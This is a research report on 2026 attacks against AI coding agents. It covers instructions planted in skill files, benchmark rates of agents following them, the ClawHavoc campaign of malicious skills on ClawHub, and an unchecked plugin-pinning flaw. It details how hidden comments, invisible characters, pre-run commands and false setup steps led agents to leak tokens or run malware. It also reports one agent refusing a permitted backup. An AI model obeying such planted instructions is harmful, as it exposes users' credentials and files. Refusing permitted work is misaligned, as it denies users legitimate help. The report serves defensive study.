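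Claude Code offers a sandbox that restricts shell commands' access to files and the network. This could have stopped the 0DIN attack, but only if it blocked DNS lookups as well as ordinary connections. In 2025 Embrace The Red used DNS lookups to take data out of Claude Code through commands that needed no approval, and Anthropic fixed the flaw within eleven days. The sandbox would offer less protection against theft of the login token, because Claude Code sends its requests to the model from outside the sandboxed shell. Anthropic could instead make Claude Code refuse to send a login token to any server named only in a project's settings. Companies with a genuine gateway would then have to configure it centrally, but this is a small inconvenience because the setting rarely changes.

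Vendors have been patching these vulnerabilities. The Hacker News counted three fixes by Anthropic in six months for attacks through configuration files alone. Users can avoid the Downloads problem by starting agents only in project folders they know. For a quick job on a downloaded file, Cornelißen suggests creating an empty folder and moving the file there first, which leaves behind any instruction file in Downloads. The new folder has to be outside Downloads because Claude Code also reads instruction files from parent folders.

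## Hidden instructions inside skill files

Developers usually install a skill on purpose and want the agent to follow it, unlike the AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, which nobody had asked for. An attacker who adds an instruction to a useful skill can expect the agent to take it seriously. In 2026, researchers hid such instructions in comments, in invisible characters and in commands that run before the model reads anything. Other researchers left the instructions in plain view, and agents often followed them anyway.

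### A comment in a code-formatting skill

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether text that a reviewer doesn't see can change what a model does with a skill. They asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, to format some code, once with a clean skill and once with the same skill plus an HTML comment at the end. The comment contained instructions to list the environment variables, read credential files and send data to an outside server.

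With the clean skill, both models simply asked for the code or the file's location. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model's tool-call text named a tool for listing environment variables, reading files or making web requests:

| Model | Clean skill | Skill with comment | Skill with comment, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | Yes | No |
| GLM-4.5-Air | No | Yes | No |

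The experiment shows that a hidden comment can work, but not how often. It covers one task and two models, and reports a yes or no for each condition rather than a rate over repeated trials. Naming a tool counted as success, so no tool had to run. A formatter might also have a good reason to read a file, although neither model named the file-reading tool when the skill was clean. The researchers didn't test the same instruction in plain view, so the results can't show whether hiding it affected the models.

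The defence combined a short prompt with blocks in the software that runs the tools. The prompt told the model to treat skills as untrusted, not to touch sensitive data without the user's permission, and to report hidden instructions. The software blocked the model from accessing sensitive files or listing environment variables. With both in place, the models said they would ignore the suspicious text. Wang and colleagues credit the prompt for this, though they did not test it alone. They are probably right, because the blocks act only after a model has proposed a tool call, and the models stopped proposing those calls.

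### Invisible characters in a skill from OpenAI's collection

Johann Rehberger, the researcher who later got past Claude Code's auto mode, hid an instruction in invisible Unicode characters instead of a comment. For *Scary Agent Skills*, a February 2026 post on Embrace The Red, he copied a security advice skill from OpenAI's curated collection and added the instruction to the copy. It told the agent to begin its reply with a set phrase, then download a script and run it. Claude Code followed the instruction when he invoked the skill. He had turned on automatic approval for shell commands, so nobody had to confirm the download.

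The result depended heavily on the model and the product. GitHub Copilot also followed hidden instructions when it ran on a Claude 4.5 model. But when Rehberger repeated the test in Claude Code on 10 February, about a week after the first attempt, the agent consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. Rehberger couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made this change on purpose. Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai, had no such protection when he checked it around the same time.

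Rehberger also scanned ClawHub and OpenAI's collection for invisible characters. Most belonged to emoji or to test files for security scanners, and none formed a series of instructions.

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often models act on invisible text. Graves asked five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions, each with a different answer hidden in invisible characters, and graded 8,308 replies:

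- Without tools or any hint about the hidden text, the models gave the hidden answer in at most 1.1% of cases.
- With a tool for running Python code but still no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11%.
- With the tool and an explanation of how to decode the text, the most susceptible models gave the hidden answer in 98 to 100% of cases.

The two companies' models also responded to different encodings, so a hidden message that works on one company's models may not work on the other's. The hidden text was only a request for a particular word, so these rates measure whether a model reads the text, not whether it would carry out a harmful command. Coding agents have the tools that helped the models decode the text. An attacker who writes a skill could also add a hint, but a visible explanation of how to decode invisible text would alert any reviewer who read it.

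### Commands that run before the model reads the skill

A model that refuses hidden instructions can still be too late. Claude Code has a feature called dynamic context, which lets a skill's author mark shell commands whose output should appear in the skill. A skill that summarises recent changes to a project, for example, can include the command that lists them, which saves the model from having to look. Anthropic describes this as preprocessing, and it works in this order:

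1. The user or the model invokes the skill.
2. Claude Code runs each marked command.
3. Claude Code replaces each command in the text with its output.
4. The model receives the finished text, which no longer contains the commands.

The model's resistance to prompt injection is irrelevant to the second step.

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (May 2026) demonstrated the danger with Clawsights, a skill that was already in circulation. Clawsights offers developers a ranking of their Claude Code use. It reads the user's GitHub token and sends it to the ranking site with a usage report. Datadog, which sells products that monitor coding agents, calls this credential theft. Sending the token could also have been a crude way to confirm who the user was, but either way the site would receive a token that might open private repositories.

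For the tests, the researchers redirected the upload to their own server. Claude Opus 4.6 read the skill, recognised that it would give away the token and refused to continue. The researchers then moved the same actions into dynamic context, and Claude Code sent the token before the model saw the skill. Claude then said it would not execute the skill, so a user who believed this would have no reason to replace the token.

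In later tests with the original written instructions, the newer Opus 4.7 ran the skill and did not identify the theft. Datadog saw this consistently, but it doesn't say how many tests it ran, and it warns against treating the result as a fixed property of the model. Still, a team that had approved a skill because its model refused bad instructions would have lost that protection by upgrading.

Skills that arrive with a copied repository are easy to miss. Claude Code loads skills from a subfolder the first time it reads or edits a file there, and from any extra folder the user adds to the session with `--add-dir`. A repository with nothing suspicious at the top level can therefore bring in a skill from one of its packages.

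Several settings in Claude Code limit the risk:

| Setting | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| `disableSkillShellExecution` | Replaces each dynamic command with a notice that policy has disabled it | Doesn't cover skills that come with Claude Code or that administrators supply |
| Deny rule for `Skill` | Stops Claude from invoking any skill, or only the named ones | A complete ban also removes useful skills |
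| `skillOverrides` set to `off` | Hides a skill from Claude and the user and refuses to run it | Doesn't cover skills inside plugins |

The first setting is the most direct, and administrators can put it in the company's managed settings, where users can't reverse it. The model can still run a command that the skill's text tells it to run, so the setting restores the model's chance to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. Datadog also recommends code review for every change to a project's `.claude` folder, and searching skills for commands that use the network, read secrets or request unrestricted shell access. It cautions that a clean search result is only one piece of evidence that a skill is safe.

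### Why a skill is harder to judge than a web page

An agent that reads a web page for information rarely needs to follow instructions on it, and many defences depend on this. Some mark outside text as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, and others fix the agent's plan before it reads anything from outside. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains why these defences are a poor fit for skills. A skill consists of instructions, so the agent can't treat an instruction as suspicious just because it appears in a skill. It has to decide whether the instruction is part of the task.

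One example is a skill for making presentations. Its design tips include a line telling the agent to back up every finished file to a central server. This is sensible if the user's company runs the server, and an agent that skipped it would be making a mistake. But if a stranger runs the server, the same line lets them steal every presentation, and nothing in the file reliably identifies the server's owner.

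One possible limit on a skill's instructions is the user's request. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes the position that a skill's instructions can't extend what the user has authorised. This rules out clear violations, such as a code formatter that reads credentials, but is less helpful when the request is short. Someone who asks for a presentation may not mention fonts or file formats, since people install skills partly to avoid spelling out such details. The fact that they didn't mention backups therefore doesn't show that making one is unauthorised.

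### How often agents follow the planted instruction

Schmotz and colleagues built the SKILL-INJECT benchmark around this problem. It has 23 skills for tasks such as editing documents, training models and handling payments, and 202 test cases that each pair a user's task with a planted instruction. Some of the instructions are obviously harmful. One, presented as a data security procedure, has the agent lock the user's files with a password, send the password away and delete the originals. Others, like the backup, are contextual, meaning they may be right or wrong depending on the circumstances.

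The researchers tested the contextual instructions with no policy on the matter, with a company policy that forbade the action, and with one that permitted it. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI each ran their own makers' models in isolated containers. Another language model judged from the command history and files whether the agent had carried out the planted instruction.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which the action occurred. When the policy permits the action, a high percentage is the correct result.

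| Model | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, forbidden | Contextual, permitted | Obviously harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6 | 45.3 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7 | 25.9 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 18.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.9 | 46.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 15.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6 | 56.8 | 85.6 | 62.2 |
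| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 42.4 | 68.3 | 42.7 |

The paper's discussion gives higher rates for some models than these detailed results do. For Haiku 4.5 without a policy, the discussion gives 41% and the detailed results give 8.6%, with no explanation for the difference.

None of these instructions had to be hidden to work. Gemini 3 Flash carried out more than half of the contextual ones even when company policy forbade them. Opus 4.5 made the opposite mistake and almost never performed an action that the policy permitted. In one run it called the policy malicious and refused to set up the backup. Such suspicion is useful against a forged policy, but it would also keep an agent from using a company's real backup server.

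A low rate can also mean that the agent did little work. Haiku 4.5 followed the fewest planted instructions, but without a policy it completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5. *SkillHarm*, a benchmark from June 2026, likewise found on a larger scale that many attacks that seemed to fail did so because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file.

Schmotz and colleagues also varied where they put the harmful part. When it was in a script that the skill told the agent to run, contextual attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for instructions written directly in SKILL.md. In many cases the model ran the script without checking it. Adding one sentence to the skill's short description, which appears in the system prompt, raised the average success rate from 26.1% to 43.7% for three models under a forbidding policy. Reviewers therefore need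 to read a skill's scripts and description as closely as its main instructions.

Single-attempt tests understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. The researchers placed each of 36 obviously harmful instructions at five different points in the skill. At least one placement worked for 66.7% of the instructions against Sonnet 4.5 and 19.4% against Opus 4.5. Changing the user's task made little difference, which helps an attacker who can't know what the user will ask.

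### Results on newer models

*EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) tested more recent models than SKILL-INJECT, using 450 attacks on three models in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. The attacks succeeded in 58.81% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49.11% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.44% with Claude Opus 5. These figures cover nine entry points for attacks, and skills are only one of them. The figures are also high by design, because the researchers kept only attacks that had worked in at least two of three trial runs and switched off the agents' approval prompts.

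The three models still differed strikingly when faced with the same attacks. Part of Opus 5's advantage came from safety mechanisms that refuse or interrupt risky operations, which can sometimes disrupt legitimate work. Opus 5 completed 73.33% of the legitimate tasks in Claude Code but only 26.89% in Codex. In Claude Code, it was also vulnerable to attacks that came in through network access and were meant to destroy data, all ten of which succeeded.

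Liao and colleagues tested skills specifically, also in October, and got much worse results. In their scenarios, the attacker controls two skills that the user runs in separate sessions. The first leaves something in a file, and the second makes the agent act on it. In one case, a skill that summarises customer support records adds to its summary a request for an extra upload. In the next session, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to the company's portal, and the second skill makes the agent also send a copy to the attacker. By then the agent no longer has the earlier conversation, and the summary doesn't show where the request came from.

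Across seven models in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, the harmful result occurred in 46.7% to 77.4% of runs. In 53.0% of all runs, the harmful result occurred and the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had no obvious reason to suspect anything. Agents followed the intended chain from one skill to the other more often when the file contained false information than when it contained planted commands. The attack works only if a developer installs both of the attacker's skills, but a single publisher can offer many skills meant for use together.

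An attack's success seems to depend less on how well the attacker writes than on which agent reads the skill file. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) had six language models write skills around 471 known attack commands and gave the skills to Qwen Code and Gemini CLI. The choice of agent affected the outcome more than the choice of model that wrote the skill. The count of successful attacks includes runs in which the agent only showed an intention to execute the command.

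### Warnings, second readers and permission lists

Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, tested the kind of warning that had worked in the two-model experiment with the hidden comment. They come from Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and from NVIDIA. With 139 combinations of task and attack from SKILL-INJECT, they compared several defences on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5:

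| Defence | Successful attacks | Completed user tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| A general security policy of 48 rules | 26.6% | 81.0% |
| A warning that named the exact attack | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| A second model that filtered each skill as the agent read it | 12.9% | 82.8% |
| A second model that rewrote the skills beforehand | 7.2% | 87.0% |

Real defenders don't know the exact attack in advance, so 23.0% is close to the best a warning could achieve here. A second model did better because the agent never received most of the harmful instructions. But it, too, has to infer which instructions are legitimate, without access to the user's task. Rewriting can also remove useful material. The presentation skill kept only about half of its content.

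Rewording the attacks weakened both versions of this defence. The researchers translated the planted instructions and used an automated search to find other ways of presenting them. They tested 43 combinations chosen as especially vulnerable, and without a defence, at least one version of the attack succeeded for 81.4% of them. Rewriting skills beforehand lowered this to 39.5%, and filtering during the session lowered it to 18.6%. The reworded attacks asked for the same actions, so a skill that passes a test with one wording may fail with another.

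Liao and colleagues built a system that reminds the agent which skill produced a file. A second model also compares each action with the user's request before the agent carries it out, but the agent still makes the final decision. On their own benchmark, the system reduced harmful results from 69.5% to 10.9%, and the agents completed more of the users' tasks than before.

Permission lists depend less on interpreting a skill's instructions. *SkillGuard* (2026) gives each skill a list of the capabilities it needs and adjusts the session's permissions to match. Across three agents, the lists reduced the success rate of contextual attacks from 35.3% to 20.7% of runs. Such a list can stop a presentation skill from uploading files, because making slides doesn't require the network. It is less useful for a skill that publishes documents, because that skill has to upload them. The company would also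 have to specify which servers that skill may use, since the skill's author should not decide this.

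## The malicious skills on ClawHub

Researchers wrote most of the malicious skills described so far to see what agents would do with them, but criminals published hundreds on ClawHub, a public registry, within about a week in early 2026. Most of these skills used visible rather than hidden text to direct the user to install a helper program first, and the program stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Published totals for the registry range from 49 to 1,184 malicious skills, partly because researchers counted different things.

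### OpenClaw and its registry

OpenClaw, the program that the unauthorised Cline release installed, is an open-source AI agent that runs on its owner's computer. It can write code, run shell commands, change files and use the network. People also connect it to their email, calendars and WhatsApp, so a malicious skill may reach private messages as well as source code. Peter Steinberger created it as Clawdbot. In late January 2026 it became Moltbot after a trademark request, and then OpenClaw.

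ClawHub is the official registry for OpenClaw's skills, which, like those for coding agents, are built around a SKILL.md file. According to *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. Antiy thinks OpenClaw's name changes also helped the attackers, because users lost track of which sites and accounts were official.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

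The first known malicious skill appeared on 27 January and posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. Over the next two days, attackers added others, including tools for Reddit and the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports 28 malicious skills by 29 January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* attributes the OpenSourceMalware report to the researcher Paul McCarty.

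The mass upload began on 31 January. By 2 February, McCarty had traced 386 malicious skills to seven accounts, and 354 of them to a single user, hightower6eu. This user repeatedly published the same skill with a few random characters added to the name, including 28 copies of an "auto-updater". The duplicates made people searching for a common tool more likely to find a malicious copy.

Koi, which sells software for controlling the extensions that employees install, published its own findings on 1 February. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had used an OpenClaw agent to audit every skill on ClawHub and then checked each finding. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reported 341 malicious skills and linked 335 of them to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, because their tactics were nearly identical.

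### From an attractive listing to stolen passwords

A typical infection went like this:

1. The user found a skill that looked useful. More than a hundred were for cryptocurrency traders, and others offered YouTube summaries, stock prices or a connection to Gmail. Some had names that were misspellings of "ClawHub". Many came with several hundred lines of professional-looking documentation.
2. In a section on prerequisites, the user read that the skill needed a helper program. This was false.
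3. The user fetched the program from another site. On Windows, it came in a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners could not look inside. On a Mac, the user copied a command from a web page into the terminal. The command displayed an official-looking address while it downloaded a program from the attackers' server.
4. The program collected the user's data and sent it to the attackers. On Macs it was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi. It takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat sessions and the keys that developers use to log in to servers.

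A skill could look clean because the harmful program was hosted on another site. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, detected the danger only when a language model analysed the setup instructions. Hosting the program elsewhere also let the attackers replace it without publishing a new version of the skill, much as the attacker in the 0DIN demonstration could change a DNS record.

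Technical experience may have made people more vulnerable. Antiy argues that developers distrust unexpected email attachments but are used to installing extra components to make a tool work. It has no data on victims to support this, but at least one attacker did design a lure for developers. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake skill-management tool that promised skill publishers better caching and compression. Snyk, which sells security tools to developers, reports that the tool was downloaded 7,743 times before ClawHub removed it on 3 February. Later that day, Snyk found that the attacker had returned with a renamed version, which soon had nearly 100 installations.

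### Deceiving the person and instructing the agent

A false setup step can work even if the agent does nothing. The user reads the documentation, believes it and pastes the command, and the model's resistance to prompt injection can't prevent that.

The agent also reads this documentation. Trend Micro, which sells security software, examined 39 skills that sent readers to a fake OpenClaw website for a supposedly required program. Whether OpenClaw followed the site's installation instructions depended on its model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it recognised the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, it either installed the program silently or kept asking the user to install it. In the second case, the attacker's request comes from the user's own assistant, which the user has more reason to trust than a stranger's web page. Either way, the attackers still needed the user to enter the Mac's password in a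 fake dialog displayed by the stealer. Trend Micro doesn't say how often it ran each test.

McCarty's group wrote about skills that used the same website and described them as deceiving people. Both descriptions fit, since one sentence in SKILL.md can mislead a person or an agent, whichever acts on it first.

Other skills needed no false setup step. They contained the harmful code themselves, and using them normally was enough to run it. Koi found two Polymarket tools that worked as advertised but contained one extra command, hidden among hundreds of lines, that gave an attacker control of the computer. A weather tool fetched real forecasts but also sent the agent's settings file, with its access keys, to an outsider.

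A few early skills were written to change the agent's behaviour. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes one that told the agent to recruit other agents and check a website for new instructions every four hours. VirusTotal thinks it may have been an art project or a social experiment. Another skill was presented as the first AI religion. Its installer added reminders to AGENTS.md and to SOUL.md, a file that defines the agent's personality, so the reminders loaded in every session even after the user deleted the skill. Its author called it harmless, but the same technique would work equally well for an instruction to run commands without asking.

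### The registry's response and the skills that followed

OpenSourceMalware contacted Steinberger and ClawHub's administrators several times before it got an answer. When Steinberger replied on social media, McCarty took him to mean that the skills would stay. But by 3 February the project had announced that it had removed the skills by hand. Antiy still found 60 malicious packages from one publisher on 5 February. ClawHub also let logged-in users report skills, and it automatically hid any skill that at least three users had reported.

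OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to scan each skill on publication and every day afterwards, and to block those it judged malicious. It also appointed the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly as an adviser. OpenClaw warned in its announcement that scanning would not catch everything, and attackers soon evaded it. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* found 40 skills from two accounts that contained no malicious code but directed users to the fake OpenClaw website. The hosting company had taken the site offline by 9 February. Skills that ClawHub had removed also remained in the project's public backup on GitHub, where people continued to copy them.

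Unit 42 looked for malicious skills that were still available between February and May, and found five:

- Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for market charts. They used ClawHavoc's false setup step with a different password stealer and a new server.
- One delivered Atomic Stealer in a file so large that many scanners would skip it. The security company JFrog had publicly identified the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.
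- One gave financial advice. It fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and told the agent always to use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without touching the skill.
- One told agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet before the launch of a new token. The publisher could buy the token at the lowest price before giving the agents any, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

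The last two made money from what the agent recommended or bought, so they didn't need to steal passwords. Unit 42 doesn't say how much anyone earned or lost. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the findings on 25 June.

### What the different totals count

Koi's count of 341 and Antiy's count of 1,184 both cover the first days of February. Koi examined the skills on ClawHub at the time of its audit, but Antiy went through the registry's upload history, which included packages that ClawHub had already removed.

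| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Malicious | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | Skills then on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Skills that seven accounts published from 31 January to 2 February | 386 | Not given |
| Antiy | 5 February | Packages in the upload history, from 12 accounts | 1,184 | Not given |
| Koi | 16 February | All malicious skills found so far, as the registry passed 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |

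Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184 packages. Antiy attributes 677 of them to hightower6eu, almost twice McCarty's figure, without saying whether it counted several versions of the same skill separately. The other account, with 390, is missing from McCarty's list. Many of the skills were copies under slightly different names, so the total is a better measure of how much was uploaded than of how many distinct attacks there were.

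Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but the registry almost quadrupled, so the malicious share fell. A separate audit, *ClawdPwned*, classified only 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills (1.9%) as likely to be malicious. It may have used a copy of the registry from before the mass upload, or a stricter standard.

The number of victims is unknown. McCarty counted almost 7,000 downloads of hightower6eu's skills, and Antiy counted 14,285 for the 60 packages it found still online. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports that a very popular skill called "Twitter" also led to a password stealer. None of these sources counts infected computers. A download did not necessarily lead to an infection, because in most cases someone still had to carry out the setup step. Download counts can also include researchers and automated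 systems.

Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports much more dramatic figures of 247,000 confirmed installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. Neither number appears in the original accounts by Koi, Antiy, OpenSourceMalware or Snyk, so both are best disregarded unless someone produces evidence for them.

### The study of 98,380 skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a far lower rate in two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both list skills that they find in public GitHub repositories, for use with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. In January 2026 the researchers collected 98,380 skills and narrowed them down in three stages:

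1. They searched the scripts and SKILL.md files for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting access keys or running downloaded code. GPT-5.2 helped to find manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 skills.
2. They ran each of these in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds. The container held false credentials, and monitoring software recorded commands, file changes and network traffic. In 762 cases it recorded something suspicious.
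3. Two researchers independently compared the behaviour of each skill with its documentation. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both considered this at least probable.

The result was 157 malicious skills. Many tools that had looked suspicious, such as password managers and security testing programs, turned out to be legitimate.

Most of the 157 malicious skills were designed to steal data. In 110 of them, the researchers found instructions or code for downloading and running an outside program, but no attempt to override the agent's instructions. These skills often also collected credentials. One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from the same template. Each impersonated a different brand and assured users that their credentials would stay private.

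Another 16 skills tried to override the agent's instructions without downloading a program, and eight did both. One email skill told the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of messages without asking or telling the user. Some attacks fitted neither pattern. One skill redirected every request meant for Claude to an outside server, as Forever Security later did with its planted CLAUDE.md. Another copied a legitimate presentation skill and added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files.

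Few of the attackers hid their text. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 malicious features in the 157 skills, and 84.2% of these were in SKILL.md. Only 16 of the features were instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters. Judging by their other figures, these 16 were spread across 10 to 16 skills, so a filter for hidden text would have found nothing to remove in at least 141 of the 157.

More often, attackers left behaviour out of the description. The researchers found 115 skills that did something a user could not have inferred from the documentation, most commonly connecting to an undisclosed server. The registries have since removed all 157 skills.

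### Why the rates differ so much

The 157 skills are about 0.16% of the collection, compared with 11.9% in Koi's first audit of ClawHub. Part of the difference comes from the stricter standard of proof. A skill that asks a person to install something by hand may do nothing suspicious in a container, and a program that waits longer than 60 seconds before acting will also pass.

To estimate how many attacks they had missed, Liu and colleagues reviewed a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed. They classed 1.9% of the sample as missed attacks, which suggests about 80 more across all the candidates. Most of the other candidates in the sample contained triggers that had not activated during the test, and some of these candidates could be malicious too. But even if all 4,287 candidates were malicious, the rate would be only 4.4%. The strict tests can't explain the whole gap unless the initial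 search also missed many attacks.

ClawHavoc explains more of the difference between the two studies' rates. Without its 335 skills, Koi's audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Six is too few for a precise estimate, but the result is close to the rate in the larger study. That rate also depends heavily on one attacker, and would fall to 0.07% without the publisher of the 85 brand imitations. So these percentages mainly reflect whether somebody had recently flooded the registry with malicious skills, and a developer can't use them as the odds that a particular skill is dangerous.

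Timing probably mattered as well. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January, and the mass upload to ClawHub began on January 31. Trend Micro later found ClawHavoc skills on skillsmp.com too, so the same study a few weeks later might have produced a higher figure.

### Later in 2026

In June, Underhill (2026) warned in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* that strangers had published on ClawHub under official-looking names. In August, TechRadar reported in *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* that attackers had copied existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. The security company Zenity Labs found that one family of such skills had 1.7 million downloads. Some of those downloads may have happened before the attackers added the malicious code, so the figure is not a count of victims.

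By then, attackers were also targeting users of coding agents directly. On 26 November, AIR Security described TrojanPony, a campaign that had been offering supposedly improved copies of popular coding-agent skills since July. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the skills contained a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder, which installed a Windows password stealer. One of the skills had passed three security scans and was still listed on the registry skills.sh, as Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* also reports.

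The original TrojanPony account no longer exists, but AIR Security counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware. Of these, 413 were forks, so the attacker had not added the malware to each one separately. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to them.

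## Plugins changed after approval: Plugin4Shell and the Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace

Some attackers in 2026 published harmless copies of popular skills and added malicious code later. A review can't catch code added afterwards, so an organisation that approves a plugin also has to make sure that users receive the version it approved. In September 2026, AIR Security, the company that later described TrojanPony, disclosed that four major coding agents never checked whether they had installed the approved version of a plugin. In October, an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the system that delivers extensions to users of the editor Cursor.

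### Commit pinning and the check it needs

A marketplace for coding-agent plugins is often little more than a catalogue file. Each entry gives a plugin's name and the address of the Git repository that holds its code, usually one owned by the plugin's author. If an entry contains nothing else, the agent installs whatever is in the repository at that moment. Red Hat (2026) warns that a single malicious commit left on the default branch reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

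Commit pinning is meant to prevent this. A commit is a saved state of a project. Git computes its hash from the files, the description of the change and the previous commit's hash, so changing one character in a file produces a different hash. A marketplace can review one commit, record its 40-character hash in the catalogue and have agents install only that commit. The author can keep changing the repository, but users shouldn't receive the changes until someone reviews a newer commit and updates the pin.

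Pinning works only if the agent checks what it has received, because whoever controls the repository may be able to influence what it returns when the agent requests a commit. After fetching the files, the agent has to use Git to identify which commit they belong to, and abandon the installation if that commit doesn't match the pin. Programmers can easily overlook this check because a repository that isn't malicious returns the right code, so an installer without the check passes every ordinary test.

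Even a verified pin shows only that the code matches what someone reviewed. If the reviewer missed a problem, every user installs it. The pin also doesn't cover anything the plugin downloads while running, as in the 0DIN demonstration.

### The check missing from four agents

AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, which Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all skipped this check. They asked for the pinned commit but did not confirm that they had received it. The owner of a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report a normal installation of the approved version. The flaw made GitHub's reference for Copilot CLI wrong, since it describes a pinned installation as immune to later changes in a repository's branches, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell*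 (2026).

An attacker first had to control the plugin's repository. The attacker could be an author who turned malicious, someone who had stolen a maintainer's account, or the repository's new owner. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest and reviewed plugins thoroughly. The flaw defeated the precautions of teams that reviewed and pinned plugins. It made no difference to people who installed plugins without pins, since a repository's owner could already send them anything.

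AIR calls the attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything, although the plugin must already be installed. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) adds that automatic updates must be on. These updates fetch code from the repository in the background, so a user who approved a plugin months earlier could receive the attacker's code without seeing a prompt. Turning off automatic updates stops code from arriving in the background but doesn't fix the flaw, because a manual update would fetch the same code.

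The repair is a single line of code, as Constantin reports in *Plugin4Shell* (2026) for The Next Web. AIR had found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the companies' public pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
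| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | The public changelog lists a change to verify plugin checkouts, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | The changelog has no entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it is retiring the product |

AIR has a commercial interest in this problem, since it sells a plugin marketplace and a plugin filter and says customers of both were safe. But the Codex changelog is independent evidence that Codex lacked the check. For Claude Code, the only source for the fixed version number is AIR's account of what Anthropic told it. The notes for that release cover dropped connections, scrolling and plugin loading speed, so a user reading them would have seen no reason to update quickly.

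As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four companies had published an advisory, according to Digital Matters. As with Comment and Control, companies that track vulnerabilities by CVE number therefore got no automatic warning. The "high" severity rating in AIR's article is AIR's own.

Copilot users should assume that the flaw remains until GitHub announces a fix. They can reduce the risk by installing plugins only from GitHub repositories. AIR acknowledges that GitHub rejects the repository setup that the main variant of the attack requires, but objects that a GitHub-only rule would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support. Digital Matters recommends that companies control who can add plugin sources and know which repositories their pins refer to.

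Restricting plugins to GitHub doesn't protect Gemini CLI, where the flaw takes a different form. Google moved Gemini CLI's consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June. People who still use Gemini CLI can't expect a fix and are safer without plugins from authors they don't know.

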